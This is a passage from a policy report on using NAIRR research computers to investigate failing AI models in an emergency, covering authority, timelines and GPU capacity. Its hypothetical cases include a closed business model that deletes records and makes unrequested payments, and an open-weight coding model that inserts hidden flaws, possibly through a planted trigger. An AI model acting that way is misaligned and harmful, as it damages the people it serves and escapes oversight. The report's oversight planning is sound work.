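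*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) gives a cybersecurity example of why outsiders need to check a company's account of its own failure. In 2023, state-backed Chinese hackers got into US government email accounts through Microsoft's cloud. That September, Microsoft published an incorrect explanation of the cause. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and company experts, investigated and reported in April 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

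Agencies can be secretive as well. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

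Similar problems affect the Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the center had stopped publishing its research and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

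Emergency duty could compromise academics' independence. A professor investigating a closed model would probably have to sign a secrecy agreement and stay on good terms with the company to keep her access. If she had advised officials during the emergency, she would be a poor choice to judge afterwards how well they handled it. And if NSF could call up the researchers it supports, some of them might hesitate to criticise the agencies in charge.

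But NAIRR's researchers already aren't wholly independent, because the government pays for much of the programme, and companies contribute to it and help decide which project gets which machine. Officials could also borrow a university's computer without recruiting the critics who work there. The independence argument is a good reason to make expert service voluntary and to keep responders off any later review, but a weak one for refusing investigators time on a machine.

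### The bodies that could do the work instead

CAISI comes closest to having a suitable mandate. According to Egan and colleagues, the Trump administration assigned the center to work with other agencies to evaluate advanced AI for national security risks, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also has better access to closed models than most academics do. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that working with the center and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

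This access depends on the companies' goodwill. Egan and colleagues note that companies shared information with the government voluntarily, and that lawyers had reportedly advised one developer not to help with weapons-related assessments because of the risk of liability and regulation. In case B, where a company's closed model deletes records and makes payments nobody requested, the company's lawyers might likewise advise it not to help.

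CAISSI is also small and unsettled. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In October the White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials to its own staff, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

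The center relies on partners for some of its technical work. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI. DualChem should help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

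Supporters of a NAIRR reserve can reply that such a small agency would need outside capacity in an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, makes the related point that a proposed requirement to test models before release would bind companies only as far as the center had the staff and tools to keep up with new models.

Computing may be the easiest of these shortages to fix. Egan and colleagues proposed raising the center's budget to $59.2 million, including $5 million for computing. If renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, the center could rent 1,000 GPUs for 72 hours for $216,000, and its computing budget would cover 23 such emergencies a year. Even the test of 3 million runs described earlier, which needs 400,000 GPU-hours, would cost $1.2 million. Private companies own almost 94 percent of the AI computing in the United States, according to figures Egan and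 colleagues cite, so an agency with some money could rent what it needed instead of taking it from researchers.

That plan could fail if no cloud company had 1,000 suitable GPUs free at short notice, or if the only company that did was the one under investigation. University and government machines would be most useful as a backup in those situations.

The Energy Department is stronger in computing. Its national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and do classified work, so they can handle material that doesn't belong on a machine for open research. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued in July 2025 that federal experts on weapons risks at places like the Energy Department were well equipped to design tests of AI models.

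President Trump also put the department in charge of the Genesis Mission in November 2025, which is meant to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models for research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) joined in August 2026 with two efforts, run through its centers for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure.

However, the Genesis Mission is also a research programme, so taking its machines for an emergency would raise the same objection about displacing science. The laboratories can study open-weight models freely but need a developer's consent to examine a closed one. Officials also do not have to choose between NAIRR and the Energy Department, because the department is already a NAIRR partner and could offer a machine through NAIRR.

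The companies that hold the models have the best access to them. In case B the developer could begin work sooner than anyone else, but it also has the most to lose from an honest answer. ARI and its co-signers wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and asked Congress to require independent audits. They are campaigners, but the Microsoft episode suggests that their concern is reasonable. In case A the model is open-weight and no company controls the copies, so even a cooperative developer could do only part of the work.

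Federally funded research and development centers are another candidate. These private or university-run institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for agencies under long-term agreements. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to use such centers to assess advanced models. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The proposal concerns routine assessment, but the same qualities would suit an investigation of a closed model. The centers look like a better choice for that work than NAIRR, whose ordinary users must publish their results. However, the centers are closer to their sponsoring agencies than university critics are.

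If each body did what it is best equipped to do, the four jobs in an investigation might go to the following groups.

| Job | Case A: open-weight coding model | Case B: closed business model |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the model did | CISA, with users who kept logs | The developer, with outsiders checking its records |
| Reproduce the failure | Any team with a suitable machine, including NAIRR's users | The developer and CAISSI |
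| Examine the internals | Universities and national laboratories | The developer, or approved outsiders on its machines |
| Test a remedy | As many capable teams as possible | The developer first, then independent testers |

NAIRR has a clear role in three of these eight tasks, all in case A. The premise that other bodies are better placed is therefore convincing for closed models but much less so for open-weight ones.

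### How federal policy divides the work

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers NAIRR and AI incidents in separate places. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), NAIRR appears under the heading on open-source and open-weight AI. The plan recommends more partnerships with technology companies through the NAIRR pilot. It also recommends a "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability" to connect more researchers and educators with AI resources, a description that fits the operations center.

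Incident response comes much later, with three recommendations of its own:

- NIST, including its AI testing center, should work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to bring AI into the standards, procedures and equipment of response teams. The equipment could include "fly-away kits", which teams carry to the site of an incident.
- The government should revise CISA's cybersecurity playbooks to cover AI systems, and require security chiefs to consult the testing center and other officials.
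- The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence should encourage people to share information about AI vulnerabilities responsibly.

None of the three mentions NSF or NAIRR. The plan also asks the Defense Department to sign agreements with cloud providers and other operators for priority access to computing in a national emergency, which is close to a standby reserve. The stated purpose is to prepare the department for a "significant conflict", so a peacetime AI failure might not qualify. Still, when the administration considered emergency computing, it looked to the military and commercial providers.

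Opponents of a NAIRR reserve can fairly cite this division of roles, but the three recommendations, which deal with standards, playbooks and information sharing, leave open who would run a failing model thousands of times and on whose computers. Egan and colleagues likewise found that the plan left gaps in coverage and open questions about authority. NAIRR could supply computing to CISA or CAISI without taking over either one's role.

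Congress could fill some of the gaps. By December 4, 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to do the testing, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

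Hashim and colleagues mention no provision that would give any of the regulators its own computing, though their comparison is short and could easily have left one out. Evaluators inside a company might not need much computing of their own, because they could run tests on the company's machines. But they would then depend on its equipment and records when officials wanted an independent answer. Verification organisations would each have to own or rent enough computing for the largest models. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers to cover.

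The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models, while most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. A halt order would help in case B but would do little in case A, because users would already have the weights on their own computers and somebody would still have to find the flaw.

### NAIRR's value before an emergency

Opponents of a standby role can agree that NAIRR matters in AI emergencies but argue that it helps most through research done beforehand. Investigators with 72 hours can apply the methods they know, but they have little time to invent new ones. The administration's AI Action Plan acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, and only research done before an emergency can give investigators a way to do so.

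MalInstructCoder, the University of Louisiana at Lafayette project on coding assistants, is an example. Investigators in case A who knew of it would already have evidence that an attacker could have caused the flaws, as well as a way to test for such an attack. They might then rule out many explanations at once. In the earlier example, checking one possible trigger took 400 GPU-hours. If previous research let the investigators discard 90 of 100 possible triggers, it would save 36,000 GPU-hours, half of what the 1,000-GPU pool could supply in 72 hours.

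The National Deep Inference Fabric offers a different kind of preparation. Researchers can use it to practice examining a model's internals, and make mistakes, without the time pressure of an emergency.

This use of NAIRR also matches what its planners wanted. The NAIRR Task Force named AI auditing, testing and safety among the fields that wider access could advance. Egan and colleagues describe NAIRR as one of the programmes that help the country notice new AI risks. In the AI Action Plan, NSF's safety work also takes place before anything has gone wrong. NSF would take part in a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, and in a hackathon where academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

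The argument has limits. NSF's total of over 800 projects covers every field, so it doesn't show how much of NAIRR's computing goes to safety. Researchers choose their own topics and may not study the fault that causes the next emergency. What they learn from open-weight models might not apply to closed ones. Someone also has to turn a published method into a tool that a response team can use, and academics get little credit for that work.

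Research and standby duty could also interfere with each other. If a provider interrupted an interpretability project to free up GPUs, it would delay work that might shorten the next investigation. Providers could avoid this by exempting safety projects from interruption, but they would have to agree in advance which projects counted.

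## Who could redirect the computers, and how fast

No single official can reassign NAIRR's computers to emergency work. NSF pays for some of the machines, other agencies and universities pay for others, and companies own the rest. Staff at the university or laboratory that houses each machine decide which job runs next. To start investigating case A, in which an open-weight coding model adds hidden flaws to programs, officials would need several of these staff members to agree.

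### The chain of decisions

A request would probably go first to the small NSF office that manages NAIRR. That office can phone the providers and ask for help, but it can require only what NSF's funding agreements specify. NSF funds university supercomputers through cooperative agreements, a kind of award in which the agency stays involved in the work after providing the money.

Under *Advanced Computing Systems & Services*, NSF's 2024 call for bids to provide research computers, universities would offer at least 90 percent of each machine to researchers through an open, peer-reviewed national process, such as NAIRR's. NSF encouraged bidders to explore ways of supporting a scientific response to a future "urgent need", but did not require them to address emergencies, so a university could win an award without promising any emergency service. The call does not cover older machines, which run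 under earlier competitions, and individual awards may include duties not listed in it.

The 90 percent rule leaves room for a short emergency. Ten percent of a year is 36.5 days, so a university could lend a whole machine for 72 hours and stay within the rule, as long as NSF measures the share over a year and the university hasn't promised the remaining 10 percent to others.

The director of the computing center makes the next decision. *Hurricane Simulations in High Gear* (Salazar, 2025) reports that NSF funded the Vista, Frontera and Stampede3 computers at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, while University of Texas money supports Lonestar6. NAIRR also offers Lonestar6 to researchers, but conditions in NSF's awards for the other three machines would not cover it. This may matter little in practice, because the same center runs all four and its director could offer any of them.

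NSF can only ask other agencies to redirect their machines. The AI testbed at Argonne National Laboratory is an example, since the Department of Energy funds the laboratory and sets the rules for its use. Companies also decide for themselves whether to help. The list of machines changes too. According to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from Argonne's computing facility, resources may leave the pilot once projects have taken up what the contributor offered, so an official with last year's list might call a provider that has nothing left to give.

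### What the operations center could do

The operations center sits between NSF and the providers, but it can't move jobs itself because its award doesn't let it buy or run the research machines. Bruch lists seven duties under the award (number 2616251), none of which is an emergency duty, and NSF mentions no emergency duties in its announcement.

Some of the center's ordinary work would still help in an emergency. Under NSF's call for bids, its staff must keep in regular contact with providers and track which resources are available and what operational problems they have. An official looking for computers with free capacity would do well to ask them. The staff also set security requirements for users and machines.

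The call also lets NSF involve the center without rewriting its award, because the center is expected to carry out "certain activities on behalf of" NAIRR's management office. That office could plausibly ask the center's staff to phone the providers and match investigators to machines. But the wording is too vague to require the center to have somebody on call at night, and it gives the center no power over a provider that refuses. NSF may expand the center's responsibilities in a later phase, depending on its performance, NAIRR's priorities and the money available.

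### What officials learned in the 2024 exercise

The best evidence on how long these decisions take comes from an August 21, 2024 tabletop exercise, a structured discussion of an imaginary crisis. The federal coordination office for computing research sponsored it to help plan the National Strategic Computing Reserve. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research center that advises the government, brought together 20 experts, mostly from federal agencies and national laboratories. Participants came from NSF, the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense, NASA, FEMA and the University of California San Diego, which now leads NAIRR's operations center.

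Cohen and Patel describe two scenarios that participants discussed. The morning scenario was a huge leak of liquefied natural gas in the Chesapeake Bay. The afternoon scenario was an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State, first as it would look after a week and then after six months. In small groups, participants wrote notes on the resources their agencies could offer, who might use them, how to rank requests, and what legal authority each agency would need. They then worked out what they would need from one another and which steps they could take soon. The organisers had sent a questionnaire about legal authority beforehand and received six completed copies.

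The participants thought that agencies could solve the technical problems of working together fairly quickly with enough attention. Getting permission to join the reserve or share resources was harder. It could take an agency months, even during a crisis, and might require a new law or an order from the executive branch.

According to participants' notes, NASA would need emergency authority to admit new users to its systems, and only Defense Department users with security clearances could run jobs on that department's supercomputers. The department could still lend experts or run its models for others. One participant wanted to amend the governing documents of shared research facilities to make clear that their mission includes emergencies. Another listed the authority to move emergency work ahead of other jobs. Several wrote about agreements between agencies, which take a long time to put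 in place.

One note states that NSF "does not own computing resource, no authority needed". If that is right, NSF's legal position is simpler than NASA's or the Defense Department's, because it would not be lending federal property. But it could not promise a machine without the agreement of the university that runs it. The note is anonymous and is not a legal opinion, so NSF's lawyers would have to confirm it.

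"Months" is an informed estimate from a one-day discussion in which nobody moved a job or timed an approval. The estimate is believable because many participants came from the agencies and laboratories that would have to ask for the permissions. No company took part, so participants were less able to judge what companies would do. The organisers chose to hear from government first and recommended bringing in industry later.

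Neither scenario involved an AI system. In a gas leak, investigators would use computers to predict where the gas will spread, and their main legal problem would be getting data and machine time from other agencies. The participants never had to decide whether researchers could run a possibly dangerous model on a shared university computer, or who could make a developer hand over its logs. NAIRR comes up once in their notes, as a way to reach academic computers.

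The participants also disagreed or were unsure about basic matters that would come up in case A. Nobody knew who would decide when to activate the reserve. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, far too many to activate the reserve for each one, but the participants did not want to wait for another event as big as COVID-19. They distinguished research on a crisis from direct operational help, such as planning evacuation routes, and noted that the reserve's planned focus was research. Case A involves both, since finding the trigger is a research problem, but officials need the answer within 72 hours to decide what to tell users.

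Cohen and Patel concluded that agencies should settle questions of authority before a crisis. The reserve's next public event, a workshop in March 2025, did only part of this. According to the workshop announcement, NITRD, DOE and NSF's *DECIDE*, data-sharing agreements were outside the workshop's scope.

### Quick routes that already exist

Computing centers already keep some time for urgent work, so officials do not have to wait for a national reserve. The fastest route is discretionary time, which a center can give out without the usual competition. NSF allows the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC), which also supplies NAIRR, to use such time for urgent projects, and the center gave some to storm researchers during Hurricane Ian in 2022. The researchers combined it with an early allocation they had obtained through the normal system and reserved about 2,000 processor cores on the Bridges-2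 computer.

The amounts of discretionary time are modest. In 2020 the Texas center planned to award 5 percent of Frontera's time as needed, shared among emergencies, education and industrial partnerships, according to HPCwire's *NSF Awards Compute Time on TACC's Frontera Supercomputer to 49 Projects*. That is the bottom of the range the NAIRR Task Force later recommended for discretionary use. NAIRR as a whole has no published equivalent, so an investigator has to approach each center separately.

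NSF can also send money quickly. Its Rapid Response Research (RAPID) grants pay for urgent studies, and NSF staff can approve them without outside reviewers. IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023) found that RAPID and a similar programme usually deliver funding in less than a month, while typical federal science grants take nine to 12 months. NSF's *RAPID responders* describes the process as taking "a matter of days".

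The pandemic shows how quickly the programme can respond to a surge in demand. In April 2020, NSF (2020) reported 3,115 inquiries about COVID-19 research and 558 RAPID proposals. It had funded 98 of the proposals, and another 63 awards were pending. By May 20 it had made over 400 awards. That pace is fast for a grant agency but would be too slow for an emergency that lasts three days.

A RAPID grant also pays for research and does not by itself give anyone access to a NAIRR machine. NSF has raised the limit for these grants, which last up to one year, from $200,000 to $300,000. At $3 an hour for a rented GPU, the full amount would buy 100,000 GPU-hours if the team spent it on nothing else. A RAPID grant would suit the slower work after an emergency, such as testing a remedy much more thoroughly than officials could in the first 72 hours.

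A researcher also cannot count on NSF being able to make an award that week. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks federal research grants, searched NSF's records for periods of five or more business days without any awards. It found a gap of 38 business days around the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and one of seven in June 2026. From President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to mid-June 2026, the gaps it lists total 57 business days, roughly one in six. Computers that NSF has already paid for can keep running during such a gap, so an emergency procedure that relies on existing awards would be safer than one that needs a new grant.

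Agreements between federal agencies are the slowest of the quick routes unless the agencies have signed them in advance. The Economy Act lets one agency buy services from another, and participants in the 2024 exercise named it as one basis for sharing computers. They also cited the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, which lets FEMA assign tasks to other agencies after the president declares an emergency or disaster. In case A, the president would have to make that declaration over a software flaw that intruders might not have used yet.

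| Route | Who decides | What investigators get | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR start-up request | NAIRR reviewers | A small amount of time on one resource | Up to 2 weeks for review |
| Discretionary time | The computing center | Time on that center's machines | Possibly hours, plus time to open accounts |
| RAPID grant | NSF staff | Up to $300,000 | Days to a month |
| New agreement between agencies | Both agencies and their lawyers | Whatever the agreement covers | Often months |
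| Allocation a team already has | The team, within its project's terms | Its remaining hours | None |

The last route is through a team already using a NAIRR machine. A team that studies coding assistants, for example, has the accounts, software and computing hours to start testing the model in case A the same morning. Its allocation is for a named project, so a careful team would first ask whether the new work fits. Someone would also have to tell the team about the problem, and no one currently has that job.

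### How centers put urgent jobs first

Storm surge forecasting shows that a research computer can serve emergency managers without giving up its normal work. A storm surge is the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes along the coast. Researchers in Texas, Louisiana and North Carolina predict it with a program called ADCIRC, which they run on computers at the Texas center and Louisiana State University. In the routine Salazar describes, the National Hurricane Center issues new guidance every six hours, an automated system feeds its official advisories into the model, and the results go to a website that FEMA, the Coast Guard and local emergency managers use to see which areas may flood and when.

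The website's team uses three of the Texas computers around the clock during hurricane season. A major storm can require priority access and extra nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer. During the unusually busy 2020 hurricane season, the center gave the forecasters emergency access during tropical storms, UT Austin reported. It interrupted work on its systems 10 times that season to run emergency simulations, according to insideHPC's *TACC's Frontera HPC System Expansion for 'Urgent Computing'* (2020). The center has done urgent computing since 2003, when investigators used its machines to help find debris in East Texas from a lost space shuttle.

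The researchers ran their simulations of Hurricane Ian on Bridges-2, in Pittsburgh, about four times a day. Decision makers received the predictions between 9 and 10 each morning. This was the team's first real-time use of Bridges-2, but the researchers had spent months testing their software on it through a virtual machine that the Pittsburgh center had set aside.

Operators can make room for an urgent job through the scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run on a supercomputer and when. They can move the urgent job to the front of the queue, but it still has to wait for a running job to end. They can reserve part of the machine, so that the scheduler starts no new ordinary jobs there, and let the current ones finish. They can also stop current jobs immediately, normally by canceling them and putting them back in the queue. Pausing them is less useful, because a paused program usually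 keeps its data in memory, and investigators would need that memory for the AI model.

Other users lose less work when their jobs are canceled if their programs save their progress. Suppose every job on the pool of 1,000 GPUs imagined earlier runs for 48 hours, and starting times are spread evenly. If the operators cancel every job and no progress has been saved, the average loss is 24 hours of work per GPU, or 24,000 GPU-hours in total. If every program saves its progress once an hour, the average loss falls to half an hour per GPU, or 500 GPU-hours in total.

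Operators can free a small share of the GPUs without cancelling any jobs. If starting times are spread evenly, 5 percent of the GPUs come free within 2.4 hours as jobs end, 20 percent within 9.6 hours, and all of them within 48. Real machines are less regular, because one large job may hold hundreds of GPUs until it ends, but the calculation suggests that investigators who need only 50 GPUs could usually get them within a few hours without anyone losing work.

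The hurricane teams have advantages that AI investigators would lack. A storm is visible for days before it reaches land. The forecasters already have accounts, run the same program each time and know who will read the results. They also earned officials' trust over many years. Their simulations of Hurricane Ike in 2008 closely matched the high-water marks measured on the ground, which Clint Dawson of the University of Texas calls a necessary step in building trust. These precedents show that centers are willing and able to interrupt research, but not that a center could do the same for investigators it doesn't know who bring a model nobody there has run before.

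### Case A, hour by hour

The timeline below compares two versions of case A. Both run from 9 a.m. on Monday, when officials learn that the coding model adds flaws to programs, to 9 a.m. on Thursday. In both, investigators use 50 of the 1,000 GPUs. The first version assumes current rules and a lot of goodwill, with a center that opens accounts in one or two days, as in 2020, instead of NAIRR's usual one to three weeks. The second assumes that NSF and the providers have already agreed on a procedure. The times are estimates because nobody has run such an exercise.

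| Time | Present rules | Rules agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Officials learn of the flaw and start looking for a computer. | Officials call a duty officer at NSF. |
| Monday, 10 a.m. | They are still trying to find out whom to ask. | The duty officer confirms that the event meets the written criteria, and a center begins clearing 50 GPUs. |
| Monday, 1 p.m. | NSF's management office is phoning centers. | The GPUs are free. Investigators with existing accounts start the first tests. |
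| Monday, 5 p.m. | One director offers discretionary time. The center's staff begin checking the investigators. | Teams compare results and choose the next triggers to test. |
| Tuesday, 5 p.m. | At best, the accounts are ready. Investigators spend four hours installing and checking the model. | Testing continues. |
| Tuesday, 9 p.m. | At best, the first tests start. | Testing continues. |
| Wednesday, 9 p.m. | If the accounts took two days, the first tests start now. | Investigators begin drafting their advice. |
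| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Officials must decide. | Officials must decide. |

Under current rules, the investigators would have between 12 and 36 hours of computing, or 600 to 1,800 GPU-hours. In this example, testing one possible trigger with 3,000 runs takes 400 GPU-hours, so they could test one to four triggers before the deadline. Under rules agreed beforehand, they would have 68 hours, or 3,400 GPU-hours, which is enough to test eight.

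Opening accounts causes most of the delay. The 50 GPUs are free within about three hours in either version. Under present rules, they would then sit idle or go back to other users while the center checked the investigators' identities and waited for signatures. Permission to cancel running jobs would save only those three hours. A list of approved investigators with working accounts would save one or two days and take almost no computing time from researchers.

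Under present rules, the response could also go much worse. If the director is on a plane, or the university's lawyers want to read the model's licence, work may not start before Thursday. The chosen machine could also be out of service. NSF's 2024 call allows a machine to be down for maintenance up to 5 percent of the time, averaged over a month. That is 36 hours in a 30-day month, half the length of the emergency, so any procedure should name at least two machines in different places.

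Even without agreed rules, a team might start by Monday afternoon, almost as early as with them, if the first person officials call happens to know a team with a suitable allocation. In 2020 the consortium benefited because the right people knew one another. But CISA officials who handle cyberattacks may not know anyone in academic computing.

### The allocation plan due in 2027

The operations center could include an emergency procedure in its plan for running NAIRR's allocations and user support, which is due 12 months after the award, around September 2027. NSF lets the center propose new methods and team structures in that plan. Emergency allocations could be a fifth type, added to the four that NAIRR already offers.

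The procedure would have to name the person who can declare an emergency and a deputy for nights and holidays. It would also have to set criteria for declaring one, a limit on how much of a machine investigators may use, and a date when emergency use ends unless somebody extends it. Participants in the 2024 exercise likewise wanted projects to know from the outset that the reserve's support was temporary. Researchers whose computing jobs a center cancels should get their hours back. Investigators would also need an exception to NAIRR's publication rule for details that could help an attacker.

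The center can write all this down, but each provider would have to sign before it was bound. NSF has the most influence over the providers it funds, and it could add an emergency clause to their cooperative agreements. It already changes the terms of existing awards for its largest facilities this way. The latest revision of NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Modifications and Supplemental Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2026) applies to new agreements and to existing ones when NSF amends their funding on or after July 31, 2026. For machines that other agencies fund, NSF would need agreements with those agencies, and the 2024 exercise suggests starting on those agreements months before anyone expects to use them.

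Even if NSF approved the plan at once, the operations center would have to take at least six months to phase in any change in how the pilot's services run, so it might not be in charge of emergency requests before March 2028. The pilot's own teams, which already manage requests and user accounts, could start earlier by trying out the procedure with one or two willing centers while the operations center writes its plan.

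## Whether the machines could analyse a failing AI model

Once investigators have permission and working accounts, they need a machine with enough memory to hold the failing model and enough speed to finish their tests before officials have to decide what to do. NAIRR's providers have such machines, but the machines are already full of other researchers' work. Universities run most of them for open science, so they are not well suited to keeping a company's secrets.

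### The machines in late 2026

The most useful chips for this work are recent GPUs with at least 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The machine list that Dahan and colleagues presented in January 2026 includes 1,360 of them in five NSF-funded systems. That is somewhat more than the pool of 1,000 imagined earlier, but each system is in a different city, and a team can't practically run one copy of a model across several systems.

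The table combines that list with newer details from the operators and from ACCESS, NSF's programme for sharing its computers among all the sciences.

| System | Operator | Main AI chips | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 Nvidia Grace Hopper | In use, with a rack of 72 newer Blackwell chips added in 2026 |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), Illinois | 456 Nvidia H100 | In use |
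| Expanse | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 H100, 208 older V100 | In use |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 H100, 264 V100 | Funded to September 30, 2027 |
| Anvil | Purdue University | 80 H100, 64 A100 | In use |
| Delta | NCSA | 400 A100, 400 A40, some newer H200 | In use |
| Jetstream2 | Indiana University | 360 A100 | In use |
| Voyager | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 336 Intel Gaudi | In use |
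| Neocortex | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 2 Cerebras systems, each built around one very large chip | Funded to May 31, 2027 |
| Frontera | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 360 Nvidia RTX 5000 | Horizon is its replacement |
| Horizon | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 4,000 Blackwell | Early users only |

Few machines have left the NAIRR since the pilot began. Oak Ridge has retired its Summit supercomputer, however. According to NCSA, Summit was among the Energy Department systems available to eight of the first 35 NAIRR projects in 2024. All ten research systems in an August 2024 briefing (NAIRR Pilot, 2024) were still listed in January 2026, although Frontera is near the end of its life. PSC has funding to run Bridges-2 and Neocortex only until the dates in the table, so a plan written now could not count on either machine for 2028.

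Horizon, in Texas, would add the most capacity. It has almost three times as many chips as the five H100-class systems together, and each chip is faster and has more memory. Yarbrough (2026), in *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, reports that it opened to early users on November 17, 2026, and brought the Texas center's total to nearly 5,500 GPUs, the most at any American university. But Horizon wasn't on NAIRR's January list, and the Texas center also gives out time through other programmes, so the calculations below keep its chips separate, as capacity that NAIRR might get.

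Horizon also has users waiting. Eleven software teams that helped design and test it are among the first to use it. The Vera Rubin Observatory, the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors and other large NSF facilities will rely on the computing facility around Horizon to analyse their data, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026).

Dan Stanzione, the Texas center's director, puts use of its older machines at "effectively 100%" all year. Users submit 477 jobs an hour to the four largest systems, and their most common complaint is the wait. In *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*, Stanzione (2026) estimated that eliminating the wait would take 80,000 servers, at a cost of about $2 billion. NAIRR's users get only a portion of DeltaAI at NCSA, which also reserves time for ACCESS projects and the university's own researchers, according to *DeltaAI Allocations*.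 The NAIRR Pilot sets no upper limit on the computing a project may request, so its rules would not stop a large investigation, but the investigation would take computing time from other users.

A few nodes on a full machine would still free up quickly. The earlier calculation assumed 48-hour jobs, which is the actual limit at the Texas center. If jobs on Horizon ran that long and started at evenly spread times, three of its 1,000 nodes would come free in about nine minutes, which is enough nodes to start work on a very large model. It would take a little over 12 hours for 256 nodes to come free.

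### Fitting the model into memory

A model runs at a useful speed only if all its weights (also called parameters) are in the chips' fast memory. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a model with one trillion weights takes up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes, and fills the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

In practice the number is a little higher, because operators usually assign whole nodes and the model needs working memory for each conversation. Bridges-2 has eight H100s per node. Four nodes, or 32 chips, hold 2.56 terabytes, which leaves 560 gigabytes for conversations. Horizon has four chips per node with about 199 gigabytes each, according to TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026), so three nodes, or 12 chips, hold almost 2.4 terabytes.

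Many downloadable models are smaller. NVIDIA's *Models* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 552 billion parameters, which need 1.1 terabytes of memory, or 14 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The model uses only 8 billion parameters to produce each piece of text, which makes it fast, but it still needs the full 1.1 terabytes because the next piece may use different parameters.

Investigators could halve the memory a model needs by storing each weight in one byte instead of two. But compression can alter a model's behaviour, so a failure that appears once in 1,000 conversations might vanish or become more common. Doctoral students at the University of Utah have used DeltaAI through NAIRR to test how accurate, reliable and robust compressed language models are, according to NCSA (2024). Investigators could search for leads on a compressed copy, but they should confirm them on the original.

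A standby reserve would be much more useful as a larger block on one or two machines than as an equal share of every machine, though it would place the burden on fewer centers. If every provider set aside 5 percent of its chips, Expanse would contribute six H100s and Bridges-2 and Anvil four each, too few on any of the three to load even the DeepSeek model. The same share of DeltaAI or Vista would be enough.

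Copying the model's weights onto the machine takes less time than getting permission to use the machine. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection would copy 2 terabytes in about 27 minutes.

### Testing, tracing and repairing

Every job in an investigation except reading the logs needs a running copy of the model.

The earlier examples assumed that one test conversation occupied eight GPUs for a minute, so 3,000 runs took 400 GPU-hours. Real systems handle many conversations at once on one copy of a model. If a trillion-parameter model handles 16 of them together and each still takes a minute, one copy would finish 3,000 runs in just over three hours, using 100 GPU-hours on H100s. With three Horizon nodes for the full 72 hours, investigators could test 23 possible triggers with 3,000 runs each.

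The estimate depends on the kind of failure. A model that works through a long task with tools, like the business model in case B, might need ten minutes for each test, and the three nodes would then get through two triggers. The estimate depends as much on the team's skill. Stanzione (2026) reports in *Horizon* that the settings that control how Horizon's chips exchange data can change the speed tenfold. Vista and Horizon also use Arm processors, unlike most servers, so software that works on an investigator's own machine may need rebuilding. A center could do this work in advance for the most widely used open-weight models.

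Investigators use the same chips to examine a model's internals, but they have to store more data. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 126 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers for every piece of text. Recording all of these takes about 8 gigabytes for a conversation of 2,000 pieces, and about 25 terabytes for 3,000 such conversations. That is a tiny part of Horizon's storage, and interpreting the numbers is harder than storing them.

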